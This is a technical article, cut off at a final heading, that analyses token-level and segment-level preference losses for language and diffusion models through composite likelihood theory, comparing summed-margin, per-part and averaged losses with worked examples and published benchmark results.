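# Composite likelihood theory applied to token-level and segment-level preference losses

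## Preference losses and composite likelihoods

A preference loss trains a language model, or a reward model that scores a language model's output, from judgements that one response is better than another. The basic version uses one judgement on two complete responses. Many recent versions work on smaller units: tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time), reasoning steps, or segments of text. Some replace one comparison of whole responses with many comparisons of parts and add up the results.

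Statisticians used this construction decades earlier for spatial data, medical studies and time series. They multiply the likelihoods of small pieces of a data set as if the pieces were independent, and call the product a composite likelihood. A good deal of theory covers when it estimates the right quantity and how much precision it loses. The literatures on preference losses and composite likelihoods developed separately, and no published paper appears to connect them fully.

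### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model writes from left to right. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens already written, which together make up the prefix, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token.

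A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia, and how many people live there?" Response A reads "The capital is Canberra. It has about half a million people." Response B reads "The capital is Canberra. It has more than five million people." Most labellers, whether people or language models, would choose A, because Canberra is a small city. The label records only that choice, without a score for either response or any indication that the second sentence was the reason for it.

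The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to scores. Ernst Zermelo studied it in the 1920s for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952. Each response has a reward $r$, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A gap of 0 between the two rewards gives a preference probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same number to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

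The logistic function $\sigma$ comes from an assumption about annotators, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator sees that value plus a personal bias for that response, and picks the response that looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, they follow Thurstone's closely related 1927 model.

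To fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with weights $\phi$, developers minimise

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), trained its reward model this way and interprets the difference in rewards as the log odds that a human labeller prefers one response to the other.

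Reward-model data contain far fewer comparisons per item than tournament data. Sun and colleagues contrast a public chatbot ranking, with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with typical reward-model data, in which each response appears in only one comparison. One comparison is not enough to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward has to be a function of the text, which lets evidence about one response carry over to others. The unknown parameters are the weights of that function.

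### Direct preference optimization

Preference training used to have two stages. The first fitted a reward model, and the second used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce high-reward outputs, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the second stage by writing the reward in terms of the language model. The method, usually called DPO, has since become a standard baseline.

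Call the model in training the policy $\pi$ and the frozen starting model the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For each prompt, the reinforcement-learning stage maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta>0$ sets the price of moving. Now define a new distribution by tilting the reference towards high reward:

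$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi_r$. Solving its definition for the reward gives

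$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

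The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. It omits the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy, so the omission changes neither.

Since the log probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

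DPO therefore yields a score for every token as a by-product. The loss sums these scores within each response and applies the logistic function once, to the difference between the two responses' totals, called the total margin.

Researchers soon began to treat the token scores separately. *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on dialogue for autism intervention, reviews ten such methods from 2024 and 2025. Some, such as TIS-DPO, give tokens unequal weights, while others, such as ConfPO and SePO, train on a few selected tokens. T-REG infers a reward for each token. The label "token-level" covers quite different statistical models, though. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that TDPO and TIS-DPO, two of the better-known examples, still assume a Bradley–Terry model for whole responses and only redistribute its signal over the tokens. The method proposed in *TokenRatio* goes much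 further and assumes a separate Bradley–Terry comparison at every token position.

### Likelihood and composite likelihood

A probability model $f(y;\theta)$ gives the probability of the data $y$ when the parameter is $\theta$. The likelihood, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1922, is the same formula with $y$ held fixed and $\theta$ allowed to vary. *Aspects of likelihood inference* (Reid, 2013) describes it as ranking parameter values by their relative plausibility. Maximum likelihood picks the highest-ranked value. The gradient of the log likelihood is called the score, which is unrelated to the score of a response, and it equals zero at an interior maximum.

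Suppose 100 independent annotators compare the two Canberra responses and 73 choose A. If the margin is $m$, the log likelihood is $73\log\sigma(m)+27\log\sigma(-m)$ and its gradient is $73-100\,\sigma(m)$. The gradient is zero when $\sigma(m)=0.73$, so the estimated margin is about 0.99. The reward-model loss and the DPO loss are both this log likelihood with the sign reversed, averaged over many pairs, with a network computing the margins.

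The log likelihoods of single observations sum to the full log likelihood only when the observations are independent. Suppose one labeller gives three verdicts, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, on three parts of the same pair of responses. If the first part annoys the labeller, they may judge the later parts more harshly. The full likelihood $f(v_1,v_2,v_3;\theta)$ has to account for this, but the form of the dependence is often unknown.

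In 1988 Bruce Lindsay gave a general theory of what statisticians can do instead, and coined the name composite likelihood. Choose some events $A_1,\dots,A_K$ whose probabilities are manageable, either on their own or conditional on other data. Each has a component likelihood $L_k(\theta;y)\propto f(y\in A_k;\theta)$. The composite likelihood is their weighted product,

$$CL(\theta;y)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}L_k(\theta;y)^{w_k},$$

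with non-negative weights $w_k$ that the analyst chooses. Three forms are common.

| Form | Product for three verdicts | What the analyst must model |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | $f(v_1)\,f(v_2)\,f(v_3)$ | each verdict alone |
| Pairwise | $f(v_1,v_2)\,f(v_1,v_3)\,f(v_2,v_3)$ | every two verdicts jointly |
| Conditional | $f(v_1\mid v_2,v_3)\,f(v_2\mid v_1,v_3)\,f(v_3\mid v_1,v_2)$ | each verdict given the others |

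"Pairwise" here refers to a joint model of two observations, not to a choice between two responses. The token product at the start of this section is a full likelihood, not a composite one, because a language model's probability for a response has the form $f(v_1)\,f(v_2\mid v_1)\,f(v_3\mid v_1,v_2)$, which equals the full likelihood exactly. It would become composite if each factor ignored some of the earlier tokens. Vecchia proposed this kind of approximation for spatial data, also in 1988.

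Julian Besag proposed the forerunner of composite likelihood, the pseudolikelihood, in 1974 for data on a grid, such as the presence or absence of a plant in each square of a field. The joint probability of the grid typically contains a normalising constant, which is a sum over every possible configuration. For a ten-by-ten grid with two states per square, the sum has $2^{100}$ terms. Besag instead multiplied the conditional probabilities of each square given its neighbours, each of which requires a sum over only two cases. Mardia, Kent and colleagues recount that later work has often moved from one large spatial sample to many independent copies of a smaller multivariate observation. Preference data look more like the latter because they consist of many prompts, each with a limited number of dependent parts.

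*An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods* (Varin, Reid and Firth, 2011) surveyed applications ranging from geostatistics and extreme weather to clustered medical data. Researchers usually chose composite likelihood because the full likelihood was too hard to compute. For a spatial field with normally distributed values, maximum likelihood requires inverting a matrix, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of sites. For some models of extreme events, Reid reports that the joint density is unavailable for more than three sites, although there is a formula for any two.

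The other motive for using a composite likelihood is that the analyst may not know the full dependence structure. Varin and colleagues observe that, with dependent yes-or-no data, a pairwise likelihood lets the analyst avoid choosing a model for triples and quadruples, and the estimate is the same whichever of the compatible models is true. This motive seems more relevant to preference losses. A Bradley–Terry loss on whole responses already takes little compute, but it is hard to specify how judgements on neighbouring tokens or steps depend on one another.

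### Consistency, efficiency and order recovery

An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true parameter as the data grow. Composite likelihoods can achieve this despite the false independence, for a simple reason. Each component is a genuine probability, so at the true parameter its score has mean zero:

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log f_k\right]=\int\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial\theta}\,dy=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\int f_k\,dy=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}1=0.$$

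With fixed weights, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, even when the terms are dependent. The composite score therefore also has mean zero at the true parameter, so solving for its zero targets that parameter. The components must still contain enough information to identify the parameter, and the standard theorems assume that the number of independent observations grows while the number of components in each stays fixed.

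A consistent composite likelihood estimate may be less efficient than the full maximum likelihood estimate, meaning that it varies more widely around the true value, because dependent pieces contain overlapping information. For example, three verdicts that always agree provide only as much information as one. The usual variance formula doesn't account for this overlap, so statisticians use the sandwich variance instead, whose inverse is called the Godambe information.

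A model is misspecified when no value of its parameter reproduces the distribution of the data. Varin and colleagues note that every composite likelihood that ignores dependence is misspecified in one respect, but the argument above shows that this alone does not make the estimate inconsistent. A wrong component is more serious. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent annotators whose majority preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. An estimate from a wrong component generally converges to a compromise, called a pseudo-true value.

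For comparisons of whole responses, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some Bradley–Terry reward reproduces the true preference probabilities, and the model in training can express that reward, then the minimiser of the population loss also reproduces those probabilities for the pairs compared in the data. They also show that the Bradley–Terry form holds automatically if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions.

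Perfect probabilities may be more than a developer needs. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model has only to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. For any two responses it requires

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0.$$

An estimation method has order recovery if its estimate converges to a reward that ranks responses correctly, even if the gaps between rewards are wrong. This is enough for picking the best of several sampled responses, but not quite enough for the policy in the DPO derivation, which depends on the size of the gaps through $e^{r/\beta}$. An estimate that doubles every reward gap has the same effect as halving $\beta$. It keeps the ranking correct but moves the policy further from the reference than the developer intended.

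### Comparing parts: three orderings

Suppose a loss splits a preference pair into $K$ parts, computes a margin $m_k(\theta)$ for each and applies the logistic function part by part. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\big[-\log\sigma(m_k(\theta))\big]=-\log\prod_{k=1}^{K}\sigma(m_k(\theta))^{w_k},$$

so minimising the loss maximises a product of Lindsay's form, with one Bradley–Terry comparison per component. This follows from the two definitions, not from a published theorem, and it comes with a condition. A component has to be the likelihood of something in the data. When labellers judge every step, such data exist. When they judge only whole responses, the developer has to reuse that judgement for each part, and the result is a copied label.

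Some current methods copy the preference label for a whole response to its segments or tokens. *HiPO* (2026) takes questions and answers from Stack Exchange, has GPT-4.1 add a three-segment version to each preference pair, and assumes that each segment of the preferred answer is better than its counterpart. Nguyen and colleagues' model treats the next token of the winning response as preferable to the next token of the losing one at every position.

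How reasonable this is depends on what the parts follow. Two more responses to the Australian question bring out the difference. Assume that the true reward gives 2 points for the right city and 1 point for a population figure that is true of the city just mentioned. (The numbers are invented, and the reward need not split so neatly in practice.)

| Response | Text | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Total |
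|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The capital is Canberra. It has about half a million people. | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | The capital is Canberra. It has more than five million people. | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | The capital is Sydney. It has more than five million people. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | The capital is Sydney. It has about half a million people. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole-response ordering ranks complete responses by their true total reward, which gives A, B, C, D. A preference loss ought to recover this ordering.

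The same-prefix ordering ranks the possible next parts after a fixed beginning by the total reward they lead to. After "The capital is Canberra.", the figure of half a million ranks above five million because it leads to a total of 3 rather than 2. Right after the prompt, the sentence about Canberra ranks above the one about Sydney because it leads to a total of 2 or 3 rather than 0 or 1. An early part generally leads to a range of totals, so its rank depends on how the response is likely to continue. The training objective in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) needs only comparisons of this kind, between candidate steps under the same prefix.

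The cross-prefix ordering ranks parts that follow different beginnings. The second sentences of B and C are identical, but the sentence is false in B and true in C. It scores higher in C by its own contribution (1 to 0), but higher in B by the total for the whole response (2 to 1). A label that ranks B above C doesn't show which of these scores the developer meant, and copying that label to the second sentences rewards the false one.

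The same problem arises in the algebra of DPO. For whole responses, $\log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses share a prompt. In a token-level version, each prefix has its own $Z$, which still cancels when the two tokens follow the same prefix. Nguyen and colleagues show that it does not cancel when the prefixes differ, and they add a correction that depends on the two prefixes but not on the tokens being compared. One version of their method scores a token by the reward expected from that token onward. The other subtracts the average of this expected reward over the tokens that the reference model might have written at the same point.

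Same-prefix comparisons avoid the ambiguity but may not determine how responses with different prefixes rank against each other. Suppose labellers compare only A with B and C with D. Adding 5 points to the reward of every response about Sydney changes neither comparison, so the data are equally compatible with a reward that ranks C and D above A and B. Unless the reward model's form links the rewards for the two prefixes, labellers must also compare the first sentences.

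A token-level or segment-level preference loss can use labels that people gave to the parts themselves or labels copied from a judgement of a larger unit. It can compare parts that follow the same prefix or different prefixes. Does the fitted reward still rank responses as intended when many judgements of parts replace one judgement of the whole response?

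## Adding up parts before or after the logistic function

The answer depends partly on where the loss applies the logistic function. Suppose two responses have $T$ parts each, and let $d_t$ be the margin for part $t$, positive when the model scores the preferred response's part higher. A developer can add the margins and apply the logistic function to the total, which gives the summed-margin loss $S$. Or they can apply it to each margin and add the results, which gives the per-part loss $P$:

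$$S(d)=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t\Big),\qquad P(d)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma(d_t).$$

In the Australian example, the first sentence contributes 2 to the true margin between responses A and D, and the second contributes 1. The summed-margin loss is $-\log\sigma(3)$, or 0.05. The per-part loss is $-\log\sigma(2)-\log\sigma(1)$, or 0.44.

### DPO as a likelihood for one label

DPO is a summed-margin loss: it adds up the token terms before applying the logistic function. It is not a composite likelihood, because each preference pair has one binary label and the model assigns one probability to that label. The token terms contribute to a single margin, much as several predictors contribute to a single regression. Dependence between the tokens is not a problem here, because no token has a label of its own.

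The label also constrains only the total. If a change to the model raises one token's score by 1 and lowers another's by 1 in the same response, the DPO loss stays the same. The two responses can have different numbers of tokens, since DPO sums each response separately. A per-part loss needs a rule for matching parts across responses and handling leftover parts when one response is longer, and its value depends on that rule.

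### Unanimous verdicts

The two losses have an exact relation. Suppose labellers judge the parts separately and independently, and prefer the first response's part with probability $\sigma(d_t)$. Now discard every pair on which the verdicts disagree. Since $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d)=e^{d}$, the odds that the first response won everything, rather than lost everything, are

$$\frac{\prod_t\sigma(d_t)}{\prod_t\sigma(-d_t)}=e^{\sum_t d_t},$$

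so the probability that it won, given a unanimous result, is exactly $\sigma(\sum_t d_t)$. For A and D, the chance that A wins both sentences is 0.644, the chance that D wins both is 0.032, and the verdicts split the rest of the time. Among the unanimous results A's share is 0.644/0.676, which is 0.953, or $\sigma(3)$.

Write $U(d)$ for the probability of a unanimous result, 0.676 in this case. The identity then becomes

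$$P(d)=S(d)-\log U(d).$$

The identity helps interpret what happens when one judgement is copied to every part. The resulting data set contains no split verdicts. The per-part loss treats split verdicts as possible, so their absence looks like strong evidence for large margins. The summed-margin loss corrects for the fact that they could not have occurred. The identity is a fact about the formulas, not a description of how people compare whole responses. It follows from the definition of $\sigma$ rather than from a published theorem.

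### Two upper bounds

A probability is at most 1, so $-\log U(d)$ is never negative and the per-part loss is an upper bound on the summed-margin loss. Multiplying out the brackets shows the same thing:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1+e^{-d_t}\big)\;\ge\;1+e^{-\sum_t d_t}.$$

The left side contains both terms on the right, plus other positive terms. Taking logarithms gives $P(d)\ge S(d)$.

Convexity gives another bound. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, and Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The total margin $\sum_t d_t$ is the average of the $T$ numbers $Td_1,\dots,Td_T$, so

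$$S(d)\;\le\;J(d)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\sigma(T d_t).$$

The averaged loss $J$ equals $P(Td)/T$, which is the per-part loss with every margin multiplied by $T$ and the result divided by $T$. Since $(1+e^{-d})^T\ge 1+e^{-Td}$, each term of $J$ is no larger than the matching term of $P$, so $J$ is the tighter of the two bounds. For A and D, the losses $S$, $J$ and $P$ are 0.05, 0.07 and 0.44. $J$ equals $S$ when all the margins are equal.

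### Why the bounds have different minimisers

Because $P$ is an upper bound on $S$, training that drives $P$ down to 0.01 guarantees that $S$ is at most 0.01. When labels never conflict, this guarantee may be all a developer needs, because all three losses approach zero as the margins grow.

Real labels conflict, either because two people disagree about one pair or because similar pairs receive opposite labels. Neither loss can then reach zero, and the per-part loss may have its minimum at a different point from the summed-margin loss it bounds. Swapping the labels leaves $U(d)$ unchanged, so by the identity above, the expected per-part loss is the expected summed-margin loss plus $-\log U(d)$, a penalty on split verdicts. Where several margins can grow in the same direction, this penalty favours larger total margins than the labels support.

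Suppose again that 73 of 100 annotators choose the first of two responses, so the total margin should be 0.99. Each response has two sentences. The table gives the total margin that minimises each loss when both sentences receive every annotator's label, with the implied preference probability in brackets.

| Loss | Both sentence margins can change | Only the second can change |
|---|---|---|
| Summed-margin, $S$ | 0.99 (0.73) | 0.99 (0.73) |
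| Per-part, $P$ | 1.99 (0.88) | 0.99 (0.73) |
| Averaged, $J$ | 0.99 (0.73) | 0.50 (0.62) |

The last column describes pairs such as A and B, whose first sentences are identical and follow the same prompt, so the margin for that sentence is always zero. Suppose $m$ of the $T$ margins can vary freely and the rest are fixed at zero. The summed-margin loss then recovers the log-odds of the preference, the per-part loss multiplies them by $m$, and the averaged loss multiplies them by $m/T$.

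The response with more votes still comes out ahead in every cell, but the multiplier varies from pair to pair, so totals from different pairs are no longer on the same scale. This can change which of two responses appears further ahead of a third, which distorts the ordering as well as the gaps.

### Gradients

The losses also correct mistakes differently. For each one, the derivative with respect to $d_t$ is minus an error term:

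$$S:\ \sigma\Big(-\sum_k d_k\Big),\qquad P:\ \sigma(-d_t),\qquad J:\ \sigma(-Td_t).$$

In the summed-margin loss, the same error term weights every part's gradient. This term is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, so a pair that the model already predicts confidently and correctly has little effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues stress that this weight matters in DPO because a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

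In a per-part loss, every part has its own error term. Responses B and C share a second sentence, a population figure that is correct for Sydney (C) but not for Canberra (B). Suppose the model has learned a margin of 4 for the first sentence and 0 for the second. The total of 4 gives B a 98% chance of winning, so the summed-margin loss applies an error term of only 0.018 to both sentences. The per-part loss applies 0.018 to the first sentence and 0.5 to the second. It therefore continues to make the figure more likely after Canberra, where it is false, and less likely after Sydney, where it is true, long after the model has learned to prefer B.

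Separate error terms direct the correction to the part that needs it, provided each part has a correct label. If the margins are 4 and −6, the summed-margin loss pushes both parts up with the same error term of 0.88, although the first is already fine. The per-part loss applies 0.018 to the first part and 0.998 to the second. If the labels are copied, however, this larger correction may be applied to a part that was right.

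### Which form published losses take

You can't reliably tell from a loss's name whether it adds up parts before or after the logistic function. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes TDPO, *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) weights tokens by a separate reward, and *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on text segments. All three losses apply the logistic function once per preference pair. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023 for image generators, applies it once per step of the generation process.

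In the table, $\rho_t = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is token $t$'s term in the DPO implicit reward. The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark sums over the winning and losing responses.

| Loss | Inside the logistic function | Logistic functions per pair | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sum_w\rho_t-\sum_l\rho_t$ | one | summed-margin |
| TDPO | $\sum_w(\rho_t+\kappa_t)-\sum_l(\rho_t+\kappa_t)$ | one | summed-margin |
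| TGDPO | $\sum_w f_t\rho_t-\sum_l f_t\rho_t$ | one | summed-margin, weighted |
| Segment rewards of Yin and colleagues | mean segment reward of winner minus that of loser | one | summed-margin, weighted by one over the number of segments |
| Diffusion-DPO | $\beta T\Delta_t$ for a single step | one per step, averaged | averaged |

TIS-DPO and SimPO, which change the weights or divide by length, also keep to one logistic function, unlike the method in *TokenRatio*.

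TDPO's added term $\kappa_t$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy at position $t$. The average of $\rho_t$ over tokens drawn from the reference model at that position is $-\kappa_t$, so $\rho_t+\kappa_t$ is the chosen token's score minus that average. Subtracting the average removes each prefix's normalising constant. Zeng and colleagues assume that the reward of a response is the sum of its token rewards, and prove that the Bradley–Terry model for whole responses then equals a logistic function of the summed token advantages. An advantage is the expected total reward after a token minus the expected total before it. These differences telescope, so their sum over a response is its total reward minus a constant for the prompt.

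A second version of TDPO multiplies the divergence difference by a constant $\alpha$ and blocks the gradient through the winning response's divergence. The formula implies a side effect, though the paper does not present it this way. When the model's preference probability for a pair is already correct, the updates for the two possible labels cancel on average under an ordinary likelihood, but not under this loss. Each update lowers the divergence on the losing response and none raises it on the winning one, so on average training pulls the policy towards the reference on both responses. The second version is therefore closer to a likelihood with a KL penalty than to a pure likelihood.

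The experiments fit this reading. Using a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data, Zeng and colleagues report an alignment accuracy of 59.4% for DPO, 60.1% for the first version of TDPO and 67.3% for the second. Diversity, measured as entropy, was 3.2 for DPO and 4.7 and 4.9 for the two versions of TDPO. Most of the gain in accuracy came with the blocked gradient and the constant $\alpha$, which add no information about which tokens people prefer. The gain also did not carry over well to other settings. When Zhu and colleagues ran TDPO on newer models, its results were very close to DPO's. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, for example, Llama3-8B-Instruct won 40.7% of comparisons with TDPO and 41.7% with DPO using one set of labels, and 41.3% and 40.8% using another.

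In TGDPO, Zhu and colleagues first train an ordinary DPO model and take its token scores $\hat r_t$. They then train again with weights $f_t=1+\alpha\hat r_t$ in winning responses and $f_t=1-\alpha\hat r_t$ in losing ones. A token with a higher score therefore gets more weight in a winning response and less in a losing one.

The derivation leaves a weighted sum of prefix constants, $\delta$, inside the logistic function, a term that DPO does not have. Zhu and colleagues prove that dropping $\delta$ changes neither the maxima nor the directions of improvement of the preference function, because $\sigma$ is increasing and $\delta$ does not depend on the policy. That is correct for one comparison with a fixed label. But when labels conflict, the likelihood is highest where the policy's margin plus $\delta$ equals the log-odds of the preference. Without $\delta$, the margin alone must equal the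 log-odds, so dropping $\delta$ shifts the fitted margin by $\delta$.

TGDPO still did well on benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues had each model write five responses per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as the training pair. TGDPO's win rates exceeded the best baseline's by up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, DPO beat TGDPO in one of four settings, 46.3% to 45.0%. Training longer, until the loss converged, lowered DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO reached 43.9%. These results support the weights as a training technique, but win rates don't measure whether the fitted margins match people's preference probabilities.

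*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) is a mixed case. It trains image-describing models with a sum of several losses. One is DPO on the whole description. Another reuses the same label but gives extra weight to the segments that differ between the two descriptions. A token-level term, a difference of KL divergences, has no logistic function. The sum of the two logistic terms has the form of a composite likelihood in which one judgement counts twice, although each term still concerns a whole response. Compared with DPO, the full method achieved relative reductions in hallucinated objects of 52.7% and 55.5% on two models. It also adds a comparison between correct and corrupted images, so these results do not isolate the effect of the segments.

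### Segment rewards inside one comparison

Yin and colleagues wanted to reward units smaller than a full response but larger than a token, because a single token may mean little by itself. Their method starts a new segment wherever the entropy of the language model's next-token distribution exceeds 1.75, meaning that the next token is relatively uncertain. The reward model scores each segment given everything before it. To train it, they average the segment scores within each response and apply one logistic function to the difference in averages. The labels are judgements of whole responses, taken from a public dataset of about 700,000 pairs.

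The next stage uses the segment scores as rewards in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Yin and colleagues compared these segment rewards with rewards for whole responses and for single tokens. Each cell shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in per cent.

| Starting model | Whole-response reward | Token rewards | Segment rewards |
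|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini Instruct | 27.1 / 31.3 | 27.8 / 27.2 | 31.1 / 34.0 |
| Phi3.1-mini | 19.4 / 19.5 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 26.2 / 28.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2 / 18.7 | 23.8 / 26.0 | 25.1 / 30.4 |

Segments gave the best results throughout, and the benefit seems to come from giving the reinforcement-learning algorithm feedback at many points in the text rather than from ranking whole responses better. In a further test on Phi3-mini, Yin and colleagues used the segment model only to produce one score per response, the average of its segment scores. The results were 27.2% and 30.9%, almost the same as with the ordinary reward model. Applying an ordinary reward model to segments did much worse, at 14.4% and 11.1%, apparently because a model trained only to score complete responses gives poor scores to unfinished ones.

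The two stages also combine segment rewards differently, since the preference loss uses their average while PPO maximises their sum. Adding a constant $c$ to every segment's reward leaves the difference in averages unchanged but adds $cT$ to the sum for a response with $T$ segments. The preference data therefore cannot determine whether an extra segment of typical quality should raise or lower the total.

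In practice, the normalisation step sets the undetermined constant. Yin and colleagues subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, both predicted from the segment's position in the response. Without normalisation, Phi3-mini's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31.1% to 19.6% and its responses grew longer. Yin and colleagues attribute this to typical rewards varying with position. The undetermined constant may also contribute.

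### Diffusion-DPO

A diffusion model produces an image by starting with random noise and removing a little at each of $T$ steps, often hundreds. The exact probability of the finished image involves every path of intermediate images that could have led to it, which makes ordinary DPO impractical. Diffusion-DPO works with the paths instead. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) derive the Diffusion-DPO loss in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* by applying Jensen's inequality twice.

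The data contain only finished images, so the original objective averages the reward over possible paths inside the logistic function. The first use of the inequality moves that average outside. What remains inside is the log-probability ratio for a whole path, which is a sum over steps. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the winner's and the loser's log ratios at step $t$, the second use gives

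$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\sigma(\beta T\Delta_t).$$

This is the averaged loss $J$ with $d_t=\beta\Delta_t$. Training can now sample one step per pair instead of processing the whole path. As a further approximation, developers obtain the intermediate images by adding noise to the finished images, which takes little computation, rather than sampling the paths by which the model could have produced them.

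Every step uses the label that people gave to the finished images. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) calls the assumption that preferences stay constant across steps a key limitation. At the noisiest steps both images are almost pure noise, so the model may have little basis for a margin. If so, the calculation with $m$ movable parts suggests that the total margin will be smaller than the labels imply.

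Papers also differ in how they write the scale of the loss. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps the factor $T$ in the formula, whereas *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) writes the practical loss with $\beta$ alone. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* that they merge $T$ into $\beta$. The merged formula is the averaged loss if the constant stands for $\beta T$, and the per-part loss divided by $T$ if it stands for $\beta$. The total margins under these two readings differ by a factor of $T$, so the fitted constant no longer directly measures how strongly the objective penalises distance from the reference.

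Li and colleagues also prove that, in a version with many sampled images, the whole-path objective has the same gradient as a particular KL divergence between the ideal and learned path distributions. They extend this conclusion to the practical loss, arguing that it is an upper bound. The theorem does not cover that step, because an upper bound can have a different minimiser from the function it bounds.

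Lai and colleagues end their derivation with a "practical surrogate" that drops the logistic function and minimises a weighted difference in denoising errors. This is neither a summed-margin loss nor a per-part loss. Because its error term never shrinks, a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin continues to influence training as much as one it gets wrong.

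## When the parts are modelled correctly: rankings split into pairs

A ranking contains several judgements, unlike the single judgement that a per-part loss copies to every part. Someone who ranks four responses judges all six pairs, so a loss that adds up six Bradley–Terry terms has a genuine label for each. These judgements depend on one another, because if the first response beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must also beat the third. The loss treats them as independent but can still recover the true rewards. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, worked out exactly which pairs an analyst can leave out and still recover those rewards.

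### InstructGPT's pairwise loss

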